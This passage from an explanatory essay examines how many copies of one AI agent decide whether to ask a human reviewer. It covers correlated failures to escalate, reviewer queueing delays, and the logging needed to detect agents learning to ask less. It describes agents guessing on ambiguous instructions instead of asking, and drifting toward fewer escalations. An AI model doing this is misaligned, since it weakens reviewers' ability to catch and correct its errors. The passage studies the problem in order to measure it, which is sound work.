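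Agents that share weights can't diverge through separate weight updates, which removes one source of non-stationarity, but they may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten agents get an ambiguous instruction, and each has a 10% chance of failing to notice that it should ask and guessing instead. On average, one agent guesses in either case below. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least five guess is about 0.16%. If they always fail together, there is a 10% chance that all ten guess.

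The copies may also all ask at once. If a reviewer takes 5 minutes per answer, ten agents asking simultaneously wait 27.5 minutes on average, and the last waits 50. If the agents all have the same question, one answer can serve them all, as with the rovers in Chung and colleagues' simulation. A main agent that collects its subagents' questions could combine duplicates before they reach the reviewer. It would be less reliable at catching questions the subagents failed to ask, because a main agent running on the same model may overlook the same ambiguity.

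Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. They have different tasks and conversations, and their outputs are partly random. No study appears to have measured how often they make the same decision about whether to escalate. Researchers could do so by giving many copies the same ambiguous tasks and comparing how often they all ask, or all fail to ask, with the rate expected if each copy decided independently.

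### What the logs would have to show

Nobody appears to have documented a failure in a deployed system caused by several agents simultaneously learning when to ask a human. This is only weak evidence that such failures don't happen, because few deployed agents seem to learn this way, and nobody could tell from the published usage data whether such learning had caused a failure.

Anthropic's internal figures show the difficulty. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The models may have improved, or employees may have written better instructions or become more willing to let errors pass. To tell such explanations apart, a company would need to record, for every decision to ask or proceed:

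- the version of the model, prompt, memory and threshold in use;
- how many requests were waiting, and whether the agent could see them;
- when the reviewer opened the request and when the answer came;
- what happened afterwards, including after guesses.

A sudden fall in questions on the day of a release would then point to the new model, whereas a gradual fall with no change of version, after a period of slow answers, would suggest that agents were learning from their own waiting times.

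Even complete logs might not prove that the agents were reacting to one another. If agents A and B both ask a human less often in December, A's requests may have discouraged B, or the reviewer may have been on holiday. The company could find out which by freezing A's memory for a few weeks while B continued to learn. Simultaneous learning would be the likely cause if B's behaviour settled during the freeze and shifted again when A resumed learning, and if this happened repeatedly with the same model, prompts and staffing.
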